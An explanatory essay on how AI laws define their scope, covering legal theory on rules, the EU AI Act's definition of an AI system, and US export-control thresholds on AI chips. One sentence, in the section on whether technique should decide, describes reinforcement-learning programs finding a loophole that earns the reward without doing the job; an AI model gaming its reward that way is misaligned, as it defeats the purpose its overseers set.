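# How AI rules define what they regulate: by technology or by function, and the beneficial uses caught in between

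## What a scope definition does and five ways to write one

Laws, treaties and regulations on artificial intelligence (AI) need a scope definition, which states which systems, people or acts the text covers. Some drafters define by technology and name a method or component, such as machine learning or a fast computer chip. Others define by function and name a task, such as choosing a target or screening job applicants. The choice matters most for beneficial systems that share their technology with dangerous ones. A thermal camera can help a mountain rescue team find a lost walker or help a gunner find a soldier. Regulating the camera itself burdens the rescuers, but a rule that covers only the gunner may take effect too late, after the camera has been passed on.

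Most of the working examples come from three bodies of rules. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty meant to ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. *Structuring Techlaw*, by the legal scholars Crootof and Ard, cites it as a framework convention, a general text meant to be extended later. It now has five protocols, on subjects such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2014 its member states have also discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision on each one. The CCW has no court or inspectorate, so each government applies it to its own armed forces.

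The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to let AI products circulate freely in the EU's single market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices and allows a larger group, the high-risk systems, on the market only if they meet a list of safety requirements. National authorities enforce most of the Act, and the European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose models.

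Export controls are national laws that require sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use them to slow the spread of weapons and deny rivals military advantages. They affect much ordinary trade because many items are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on most licences for such items; in the EU, national authorities do so under a common regulation. Exporters first check their own products against a published list.

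### Aim and scope

Each of these texts is meant to prevent a harm. Officials usually have to act before the harm happens, so drafters base the rule on a visible feature that tends to go with it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built his account of rules on this substitution in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A legislature that wants only responsible people to drive sets a minimum age of sixteen. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it allows many adults who drive badly. Both terms are relative to the rule's own aim. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign has both problems, since it excludes a well-behaved guide dog and its wording would allow a pig.

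The best-known discussion of the problem is *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the Oxford philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but Hart thought the answer was much less clear for bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which logic cannot settle and somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. He expected debatable cases to keep arising because people continually invent variants on familiar things.

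Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but on a pedestal it makes no noise and endangers nobody. Fuller argued that people can apply the rule to an ordinary car without thinking about the rule's purpose only because a noisy car conflicts with every plausible purpose it could have.

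Fuller's other example is better because the rule in it errs in both directions. A statute sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, and is clearly aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the statute covers the passenger but not the man with the blanket. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and freed the passenger would have betrayed the law, and he clearly thought not.

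Fifty years later Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, agreed with Fuller that such rules give bad results but disagreed about the remedy. The wording of the station rule is clear, but it gives the wrong answer. Schauer argued that a legal system sometimes has to accept the wrong answer so that judges, bureaucrats and police officers can't rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. The consequences can be serious. One case he cites, from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, is that of a surgeon who breaks a law against drawing blood in the streets by performing an emergency operation.

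Much therefore depends on how strictly officials follow the wording. Schauer's earlier article distinguishes treating a rule as a rule of thumb, to be dropped whenever it misfires, from treating it as "entrenched" and following it even then. A police officer who can ticket anyone driving over fifty-five miles an hour decides only how fast the car was going, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides nearly everything. Real systems lie somewhere between, and the broader the category in a rule, the more often it will fit a case badly.

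Schauer also noticed that officials can correct one kind of misfit on the spot more easily than the other. An official who lets the guide dog in despite a ban on dogs appears to claim less power than one who stretches the ban to keep out a pig, though Schauer warned that this impression depends on a prior view about which mistakes by officials are worse. If the impression is right, drafters have a reason to write broad rules and rely on officials to be lenient. But this makes planning harder, because a hospital that wants to buy a delivery drone cannot count on an inspector's leniency.

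### Five lines

Drafters of technology rules can define scope by five kinds of feature. A technique-based definition depends on how engineers built the system, so a law might cover every program that learned its behaviour from data. A performance threshold depends on a measured quantity, as when an exporter needs a licence for any chip that exceeds a stated number of operations per second. A capability-based definition depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker intended. For example, a treaty might ban any weapon that can select and attack a person without human approval. A purpose-based definition depends on the use that the maker intends and declares, so software sold for diagnosing cancer falls under medical law, but the same code sold for teaching students does not. End-use control depends on the recipient and the recipient's plans, so a government may let a firm sell a thermal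 camera to a fire brigade but not to a foreign missile programme.

These lines require different evidence. To judge technique, an inspector needs the design files or the code. Checking a performance figure requires a test bench and a definition of the unit. Judging capability requires a trial, which shows only what the testers managed to get the system to do. The evidence of purpose is the label and the manual, both of which the maker writes. End use happens in the future, often in another country. The features that are easiest to prove tend to be the least closely tied to the harm. An inspector can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon but learns very little from it about what the buyer will do with the chip. A buyer's plan to arm a drone is much closer to the harm itself, but it may be impossible to document.

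"Function" can mean capability, purpose or end use, and the same object can be a vehicle in one sense but not another. Fuller's truck is a vehicle by capability because it can drive, and by purpose because its makers built it to carry soldiers. It is not a vehicle by end use, because its owners now use it as a monument. Schauer's discussion of the example includes support for each reading. One sensible meaning of "vehicle" requires that the thing can move, which would exclude a tank with its parts welded fast. A dictionary he cites requires that people use the thing for transport. Yet everyone understands the phrase "disabled vehicle", which makes sense only if a car that cannot move is still a vehicle, presumably because of what it was for. A tea trolley that students ride down the hill in the park is a vehicle by capability and end use but not by purpose, because its makers didn't intend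 it to be one.

A proposal to regulate AI "by function" therefore leaves open whether function means intended purpose, capability or present use. For example, a drone designed for rescue work might be able to carry a small bomb, and an army might buy it for mapping. The drone is then a rescue device by purpose, a possible weapon by capability and a mapping tool by present use.

### Rules fixed in advance and standards applied afterwards

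A drafter must also decide when to settle the details. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, with standards, whose content a judge or agency supplies afterward. "Do not exceed fifty-five miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. Rules generally take more work to create, because someone has to study the subject and settle the details in advance. Standards generally take more work to use, because each person and court has to work out what they require. Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that nobody has yet spelled out.

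Let *D* be the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard, *s* the saving each time someone applies the rule, and *n* the number of times that happens. On cost alone, the rule is better when *n* × *s* is greater than *D*. Customs officers check thousands of chip shipments a year, so *n* is large, which favours a published number. For a new kind of weapon that two states are developing in secret, *n* is small and *D* is large, so a standard looks better. The inequality leaves out the harm that misfits cause, and it assumes that the rule stays useful long enough to recover the drafting cost. Where the technology changes every year, lawmakers may pay *D* repeatedly.

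Standards also carry a legal risk. Montana once told drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent", and in 1998 the state's highest court struck the provision down as too vague. Schauer describes similar wordings as all penumbra, with no core of clear cases.

### The dispute over technology-neutral law

Lawmakers are often told to write technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever device or method people use. Reed (2007) complained in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that advocates use the term to mean several different things. Koops (2006) had already sorted the meanings into four aims in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, which Crootof and Ard list: to regulate effects, to treat online and offline conduct as equivalent, to avoid favouring one technology over another with similar effects, and to write law that lasts. A rule can serve one of these aims without serving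 the others.

Technological neutrality is also a matter of degree. Crootof and Ard give four possible rules for a park, from narrowest to broadest: no AK-47s, no guns, no weapons, and no activities that might hurt others. Each broader rule covers more future inventions but leaves more to interpretation. Crootof and Ard treat this breadth as separate from the choice between precise rules and vague standards. An ordinance that forbids noise above 50 decibels at night is precise but applies to any source of noise, while a town's standard telling leaf blower users to "exercise courtesy" is vague but applies to only one machine.

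The main argument for neutral drafting is durability. United States copyright law restricts unauthorised copying "by any method now known or later developed", so Congress need not amend it for each new copying machine. Neutral rules can also let engineers find their own solutions. In Crootof and Ard's example, Rwanda set a safety threshold for civilian drones, such as a maximum stopping time, and let companies decide how to meet it. Finally, vague neutral language can help opposing parties agree on a text. States with very different views on autonomous weapons may all accept "meaningful human control" while disagreeing about what it requires. This last advantage is doubtful, because the disagreement returns when an army uses such a weapon and interprets the phrase for itself.

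Crootof and Ard object that technology-neutral rules gain flexibility by giving up clarity, and that they shift power from lawmakers to whoever applies the text, including the companies being regulated. For example, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have read it as a safeguard for free speech, but Airbnb has invoked it against local restrictions on short-term property rentals. Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) argues for technology-specific rules on police powers. For copyright, Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) proposes categories for particular technologies, an agency to keep them up to date, and a compulsory licence for any invention that fits none of them. The licence would be a middle option between free use and a court order that shuts the business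 down. Linford's reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing* (2016), doubts that the change would fix as much as Greenberg hoped and attributes some of the trouble to judges who departed from neutrality. Greenberg's default is still worth considering outside copyright, because most scope definitions treat an unforeseen system as either wholly covered or wholly exempt. A holding category would let officials put off that choice while they learn what the system does.

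Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, thought both camps expected too much of drafting. She argued that new technology matters to law when it lets people do things they could not do before, as railways and in vitro fertilisation did. It can create a need for special laws, leave people uncertain how old rules apply, make those rules over- or under-inclusive, or remove the premise on which they rested. Careful neutral wording can treat existing technologies fairly, but it cannot guarantee a good fit with conduct that nobody has yet imagined. She would rather rely on agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep revising the law. She also distinguished tax lawyers who hunt for loopholes, and so make a provision under-inclusive on purpose, from the inventors of the railway, who were not trying to evade any law. AI rules have to deal with both new inventions that were not designed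 to avoid them and manufacturers who modify a product to keep it just below a threshold.

Koops himself favored a compromise in which legislation is abstract enough to last as technology changes but specific enough that people know where they stand. The right balance depends on the goal of the rule, how fast the technology is moving, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room interpreters have. He suggested laws on several levels, with abstract provisions at the top and concrete ones below that lawmakers evaluate periodically. American law on digital locks has a similar structure. A general statute forbids people to break the locks on copyrighted works, and officials consider requests for exemptions every three years. Crootof and Ard count fourteen classes of works that these exemptions have covered.

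### Three systems that share technology with dangerous ones

Three systems serve as practical tests of these choices. One is a small search drone that flies over a dark valley after a flood. Its thermal camera detects infrared radiation, so warm bodies stand out against cooler ground. Software on board picks out human shapes, steers the drone towards one and drops a packet of medicine. Finding a person by heat, approaching them and releasing a load are also the steps of an attack, and someone who replaced the medicine with a grenade would have to change very little else.

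Another is a self-driving cargo vehicle, on wheels or in the air, that carries food or blood to a clinic cut off by fighting or bad weather. It plans its own route and avoids obstacles. Unlike the search drone, it needs to detect people only to avoid hitting them. An army could use it to carry ammunition to its troops, which would make it part of a war effort but not a weapon. If the army loaded the flying version with explosives and sent it on a one-way trip, it would be a weapon, with the same range and payload it had when supplying the clinic.

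The third is software that ranks emergency patients. A nurse enters a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and symptoms, and the program estimates how urgent the case is and places the patient in the queue. It has no camera or engine and can run on an ordinary office computer. The same method, sorting people by a score learned from past records, would also work for a military unit that ranks targets. But the more immediate danger is that a hospital uses the program as intended and a wrong score leaves someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. An export official's check that the buyer really is a hospital does not reduce that danger.

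## Defining by technique: what counts as an AI system in EU law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, defined AI systems by technique. An AI system was software built with at least one method listed in Annex I and able to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations for goals set by people. The list had three groups: machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems that apply rules written by specialists; and a mixed group of statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation.

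Critics objected mainly that the definition would cover a great deal of conventional software, as Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) recount in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* A spreadsheet that fits a trend line uses a statistical method, and a route planner uses search. Other scholars worried that a closed list would omit new techniques, and they doubted that officials could update it fast enough. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took the annex out of its 2022 compromise text and moved the techniques into two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation. There it named logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as a kind of machine learning. The adopted Act still has a recital on techniques, but it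 no longer mentions logistic regression, and people have argued about that method's status ever since.

The replacement wording came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that issues non-binding recommendations. Its 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Commission had already borrowed most of this in 2021 and added the annex. In November 2023 the OECD revised its text, so that an AI system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revision also added content to the possible outputs, which brings in programs that write or draw, and allowed objectives to be implicit. Digital Watch reported in *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* that the OECD made these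 changes expecting the EU to use them. Inference gave the EU's drafters another way to separate AI from ordinary software, so they no longer needed the annex.

Some research supported starting from the OECD's text. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 AI researchers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, whether six products were AI. The voice assistant Siri got 93% agreement, automated licence plate readers 80%, and software that matches faces to police booking photographs 74%. Only 11% thought a thermal camera was AI, and nobody thought binoculars were. The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, at 60%, was a borderline case, like roller skates under Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. In a second survey, of 86 researchers, about two-thirds preferred definitions based on reasoning correctly or achieving specified goals over definitions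 based on resemblance to people.

Krafft and colleagues read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared machines with humans, and 15 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. They worried that officials who imagine a humanlike machine would overlook the license plate readers that police already use. They recommended the OECD's 2019 definition partly because it covers them.

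### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". For explicit or implicit objectives, the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. The European Commission approved the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means.

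"Machine-based" covers any combination of hardware and software. The Commission included quantum computers, and even biological systems if they can compute. The requirement excludes a nurse adding up points on a printed chart, but it doesn't exclude any computer program.

Autonomy means some independence from human involvement, so the Commission excluded systems that a person operates by hand throughout. A program that needs someone to type in the data but then produces its result unaided counts as autonomous, so nearly all software meets this element of the definition. Poretschkin and Naeven note, however, that the Commission added that no human should have "explicitly and exactly specified" the output. If this means that a program following human-written rules lacks autonomy, the element repeats the test of inference; otherwise, ordinary software meets it.

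Adaptiveness means a system keeps learning while in use. The word "may" in the definition makes this optional, so a neural network that stops learning before it is sold still counts as an AI system.

The objectives can be goals written into the code, such as minimising a measure of error, or goals an observer could deduce from the system's behaviour. It is hard to think of a program with neither. The Commission distinguished objectives from intended purpose. A triage program might have the objective of predicting heart attacks accurately and the purpose of helping nurses decide whom to see first. Purpose matters a great deal for the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it does not affect whether a system is AI.

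The Act gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. A dashboard that charts last month's sales and recommends nothing falls outside the definition, although the Commission's stated reason is that it does not learn, reason or model. The last element, influence on an environment, excludes very little because data flows count as a virtual environment. In a later revision of *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), Schuett thought that a similar phrase in the 2021 draft played no meaningful role.

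The remaining criterion is inference, a word Recital 12 uses in two senses. One is producing outputs from inputs, which happens mostly in use, and the other is deriving models or algorithms from data, which happens mostly during development. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as a reference to development. It accepts two families of technique, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which are two of the three groups from the deleted annex. In *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, lawyers at CMS concluded that the legislature had particular technologies in mind but committed itself to only a bare minimum in Article 3(1).

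Poretschkin and Naeven call inference a structural criterion rather than a purely functional one. So although the Act's definition looks technology-neutral, the element that excludes the most programs depends on technique. Two programs can take the same inputs and give the same answers, yet only one may be an AI system because their developers used different techniques.

### The Commission's four exclusions

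Recital 12 excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission turned this into four groups of systems outside the definition:

- systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up the cloud physics in a weather simulation or allocates bandwidth on a satellite;
- basic data processing, such as a database query for everyone who bought a product last month;
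- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates positions with a fixed formula;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Few people would call last week's average temperature AI, but the Commission's reasons for its exclusions are problematic. It excludes the chess program because the program applies predefined rules and does not learn from data. But it also names "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that make a system AI, and looking ahead through possible moves is a search.

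A simple prediction system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could match its performance, even if it technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this exempts a badly trained neural network that forecasts no better than an average. Schuett repeats a similar objection to definitions of AI that require a system to achieve its goals, since they would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

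The passage on optimisation caused the biggest dispute. It excludes systems used to "accelerate and approximate" traditional methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission explained that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that long-established use may be a sign of this. Under Recital 12, however, the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing.

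Readers disagreed about whether the passage excluded logistic regression. On 6 February 2025, Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex, in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, that it did. The next day, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression was covered. The ICCL cited a later paragraph that distinguishes improving a system's computing performance from adjusting its decision-making model. On this reading, the definition covers regression that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, but not regression that only speeds up a calculation. The ICCL also thought it irrelevant how long a method had been in use.

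The ICCL's reading fits Recital 12 better, because the recital includes systems that learn from data in the definition. The exclusion also cannot be as broad as it appears. As Poretschkin and Naeven observe, developers fit every machine-learning model by mathematical optimisation, so a general exemption for optimisation would exclude every such model. Still, both authors regard either reading as open. Companies have an interest in the narrower definition. Trade bodies told the Commission during its consultation that they doubted regression was AI. The law blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), expected businesses to welcome the exclusion of regression but found no obvious logic behind the examples as a whole.

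*How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, argues that there is no technical basis for calling a neural network AI but not a regression. A single neuron multiplies, adds and normalises, which is roughly what a regression does. This argument is weaker than it looks, because many neurons together can represent relationships that one weighted sum cannot. For example, a network can learn that a slow pulse is alarming only in a patient with a fever, while a regression will miss this unless someone adds that combination by hand. But the blog is right that a lawyer could not sensibly draw the line at any particular number of neurons.

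It also complained that the guidelines exclude rule-based expert systems. That complaint is mostly wrong, because the Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. But elsewhere the Commission mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the AI ones.

In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters recalled the old idea that AI is whatever computers still can't do, and called it "hardly a principled basis" for a definition. It doubted that confusion over the definition mattered much in practice, because the Act's main duties apply to a few narrow categories and it expected that the technology needed for those uses would often clearly be AI. Credit scoring is a counterexample, since it is on the Act's list of high-risk uses but lenders commonly do it with logistic regression.

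### A patient score computed in three ways

Medicine has the same problem. One example is a program, similar to the triage software described earlier, that warns hospital staff when a patient on a ward is likely to deteriorate. A nurse enters the patient's breathing rate, pulse and other measurements, and a doctor comes to the bed if the score is high.

In one version, a panel of doctors has written a fixed table of points. Suppose the table gives three points for 25 or more breaths a minute and two for a pulse above 110, and five points trigger the alarm. A patient with 26 breaths a minute and a pulse of 120 scores five.

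In another version, the developer uses logistic regression. The program multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a number *z*, and converts *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The doctors choose the measurements, and an algorithm sets the weights from past patients' records. With invented weights, *z* might be −9 + 0.15 × breaths + 0.03 × pulse. The same patient then has a *z* of −1.5 and an 18% risk of deterioration, while someone with 16 breaths and a pulse of 80 has a risk of about 1.5%. An alarm set at 15% would call the doctor to the same patient as the table did.

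The third version is a neural network, which passes the measurements through several layers of such formulas and learns which combinations matter.

Poretschkin and Naeven developed a scale for cases like these. They applied it to credit scorecards, which also turn a few facts about a person into the odds of a bad event, so it carries over easily. At level 0, people have fixed the whole calculation in advance. At level 1, data determine the numbers in a formula that people chose. At level 2, data also determine which of the options people listed are used, such as which measurements to include. At level 3, data determine the structure, such as the branches of a decision tree. At level 4, as in neural networks, data also determine the features the system uses in its calculation. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that level 0 is outside the Act's definition, that levels 3 and 4 are inside, and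 that levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

| How the developer made the patient score | Level | AI system under Article 3(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrote a table of points | 0 | Probably not |
| Doctors chose the measurements, data set the weights | 1 | Disputed |
| An algorithm also chose the cut-off points for each measurement | 3 | Yes |
| Neural network | 4 | Yes |

Even the doctors' table might count as an AI system. The scale covers only systems that learn from data and leaves out logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The expert systems that the Commission counts as AI encode the knowledge of medical experts and draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms, and the table does something close to that. A lawyer could answer that an expert system chains rules together to reach a conclusion, while the table only adds. The Commission's passing mention of non-AI expert systems would slightly support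 that argument.

The middle rows are harder because nearly identical finished products can be at different levels. Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 borrower records, keeping 30% aside for testing. For the automated card, which is at level 3, a decision-tree algorithm picked the cut-offs and an automatic procedure picked the variables. For the manual card, which is at level 1, people picked both by hand. Both cards then used logistic regression and converted the result into points. For a history of none, one, or two or more payments between 30 and 59 days late, the automated card gave 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual card gave 8, −14 and −29. On a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the automated card scored 0.852 and the manual card 0.850.

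A nurse holding two patient scores, one produced each way, could not tell which came from the AI system. An inspector who examined only the final formulas could not tell either, because both are logistic regressions. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore argue that lawyers must look at the whole development process.

Their analysis also suggests that a vendor could take its patient score out of level 3 by having employees redraw the bands. The employees would need to replace the algorithm's cut-offs with their own, which removes the capability to infer that came from those cut-offs. If they only merged two of the algorithm's bands, the system would stay at level 3. In the credit experiment, the manual method was only slightly less accurate. Redrawing the bands for this purpose would be the kind of deliberate avoidance that Bennett Moses associated with tax lawyers.

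In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amendment that postpones the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for safety components in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Whether technique should decide

Some dangers come from the technique. Schuett sorts the causes of AI risk into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. His examples of the first include reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The program may damage things the reward doesn't cover, or find a loophole that earns the reward without doing the job. He also cites supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled data and can reproduce the prejudices in it.

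The patient score shows how opacity might cause harm. Someone who doubts the doctors' table can see that breathing rate contributed three points and argue about whether it should. A neural network could have learned to rely on a factor nobody chose. For example, nurses check patients more often when they are worried about them, so a network trained on hospital records might treat frequent measurements as a warning sign. If the hospital then switched to automatic monitors that measure every patient every minute, the network's warnings would become unreliable without any visible fault. Tests on fresh data and careful records would help catch this, and a table of points needs much less of either.

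But technique is only a proxy for opacity, and it works best at the extremes. A table of points from a regression is as easy to read as one that doctors wrote. A rule-based system with thousands of interacting rules may be very hard to follow, even though people wrote every rule.

Technology's Legal Edge proposes testing for unpredictability directly instead. Borrowing from a 2022 British government proposal, it suggests regulating systems by their adaptability and autonomy, with the heaviest duties on those that score high on both. But if the patient network's developer froze it before sale and a nurse acts on its warnings, the network would score low on adaptability and fairly low on autonomy. It would then be lightly regulated even though nobody can explain its answers.

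The main objection to defining AI by technique is that harm depends on how a system is used. A patient whose decline goes unnoticed is harmed just as much if the faulty table was written by doctors, and a crude table that misses more patients than a neural network is more dangerous. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. They warn that California's law on social media bots is so broad that it might treat someone as a bot for using an ordinary smartphone, and that American vehicle safety standards, which presume human drivers, could keep self-driving cars off the road even if they drive better than people. They recommend regulating behaviour where possible, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law must tell robots from other things, they want courts to decide case by case using functional criteria. If written definitions are necessary,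 they would have regulators write them and keep them short-lived.

This works well for dangerous driving, which a police officer can see. It works less well for a program that scores patients' risk, because very ill people often deteriorate anyway and one missed warning is weak evidence of a fault. Regulators have to check such a program before hospitals depend on it, and what they should check depends partly on how it was made. Schuett proposes combining criteria, so that a law might cover only facial recognition that police use and that relies on supervised learning. He thought the 2021 draft already worked roughly like this, with the annexes on techniques and uses providing the substance and the term AI an "empty shell".

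The adopted Act keeps the list of high-risk uses but replaces the list of techniques with the definition in Article 3(1). An overly narrow definition is now a more serious error than an overly broad one, because the Act's duties don't apply to a system outside the definition, even if its use is on the high-risk list. An overly broad definition does little harm, since the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no duties under the Act. This is a reason to prefer the ICCL's broad reading, though it would add paperwork for some simple and well-understood scorecards.

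Schuett thought that definitions based on technique cover harmless systems and miss harmful ones, but that they are precise and the information needed to apply them is easy to obtain. Those two advantages hold for a narrow term such as reinforcement learning. But to apply Article 3(1) to a patient score, an inspector may have to find out who chose each cut-off years earlier, which the finished program will not show.

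## Defining by measured performance: chips and training compute

Two groups of AI rules rely on technical measurements, such as a chip's speed, which anyone can look up. US export controls cover chips above certain levels of processing performance, and laws in the EU and two US states cover AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Neither number measures harm, but lawmakers use them because the most capable AI has generally needed the fastest chips and the longest training runs.

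### How export officials score a chip

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists AI chips as controlled goods under entry 3A090. To measure a chip's performance, BIS counts one kind of calculation, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The computation in neural networks consists mostly of these steps.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula for a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

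TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates the chip could perform at its theoretical peak, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Including it puts chips that do many rough calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer precise ones. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

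Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips, counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the figure by adding cheap, older silicon.

Entry 3A090 has two tiers for processors:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
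- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its data sheet gives twice that figure by assuming that the chip can skip many zeros, a shortcut that BIS ignores. The TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. Nvidia's RTX 4090 can perform about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of 609 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of 5,285 and a density of 8.7. Both products are above the 3A090.a threshold, although the RTX 4090 is a graphics card for playing video games at home.

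### From the 2022 limit to the 2026 rules

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links hold back the whole cluster. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800. Both modified chips kept their full processing speed and needed no licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024,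 on 2,048 H800s.

BIS revised the entry a year later, after learning that some chips outside it were nearly as good for training AI as the chips it covered, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS dropped the condition on links between chips, which brought in the A800 and H800, and added a performance density criterion to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

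Suppose a company divides a chip with a TPP of 6,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,600, far below 4,800, but its density is still 8, so the entry covers it. The density threshold of 5.92 fits this reasoning, because a chip with that density and a TPP of 4,800 would measure 811 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that manufacturers can print in one piece. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600 at any density, so a buyer willing to connect a great many small chips can still use the workaround.

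Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, below the nearest thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. It lowered both figures by disabling much of a full-sized chip, as the disabled parts still counted towards the area used to calculate density. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters most when people use a finished model, because the chip reads the model's weights again for each word it generates. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, and 3A090 had no limit on memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders, and the government reversed its position that summer.

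The H20's designers closely resemble Bennett Moses's tax lawyers, who hunt for loopholes. But it is hard to call their conduct evasion. BIS had published a limit, and Nvidia made a slower chip that was worse at what BIS was worried about, which was partly what the rule was meant to achieve.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried a much broader approach with its AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS, the rule extended the controls on chips in 3A090.a and added controls on the weights of some unpublished AI models. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the main compliance date as 15 May 2025. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced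 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

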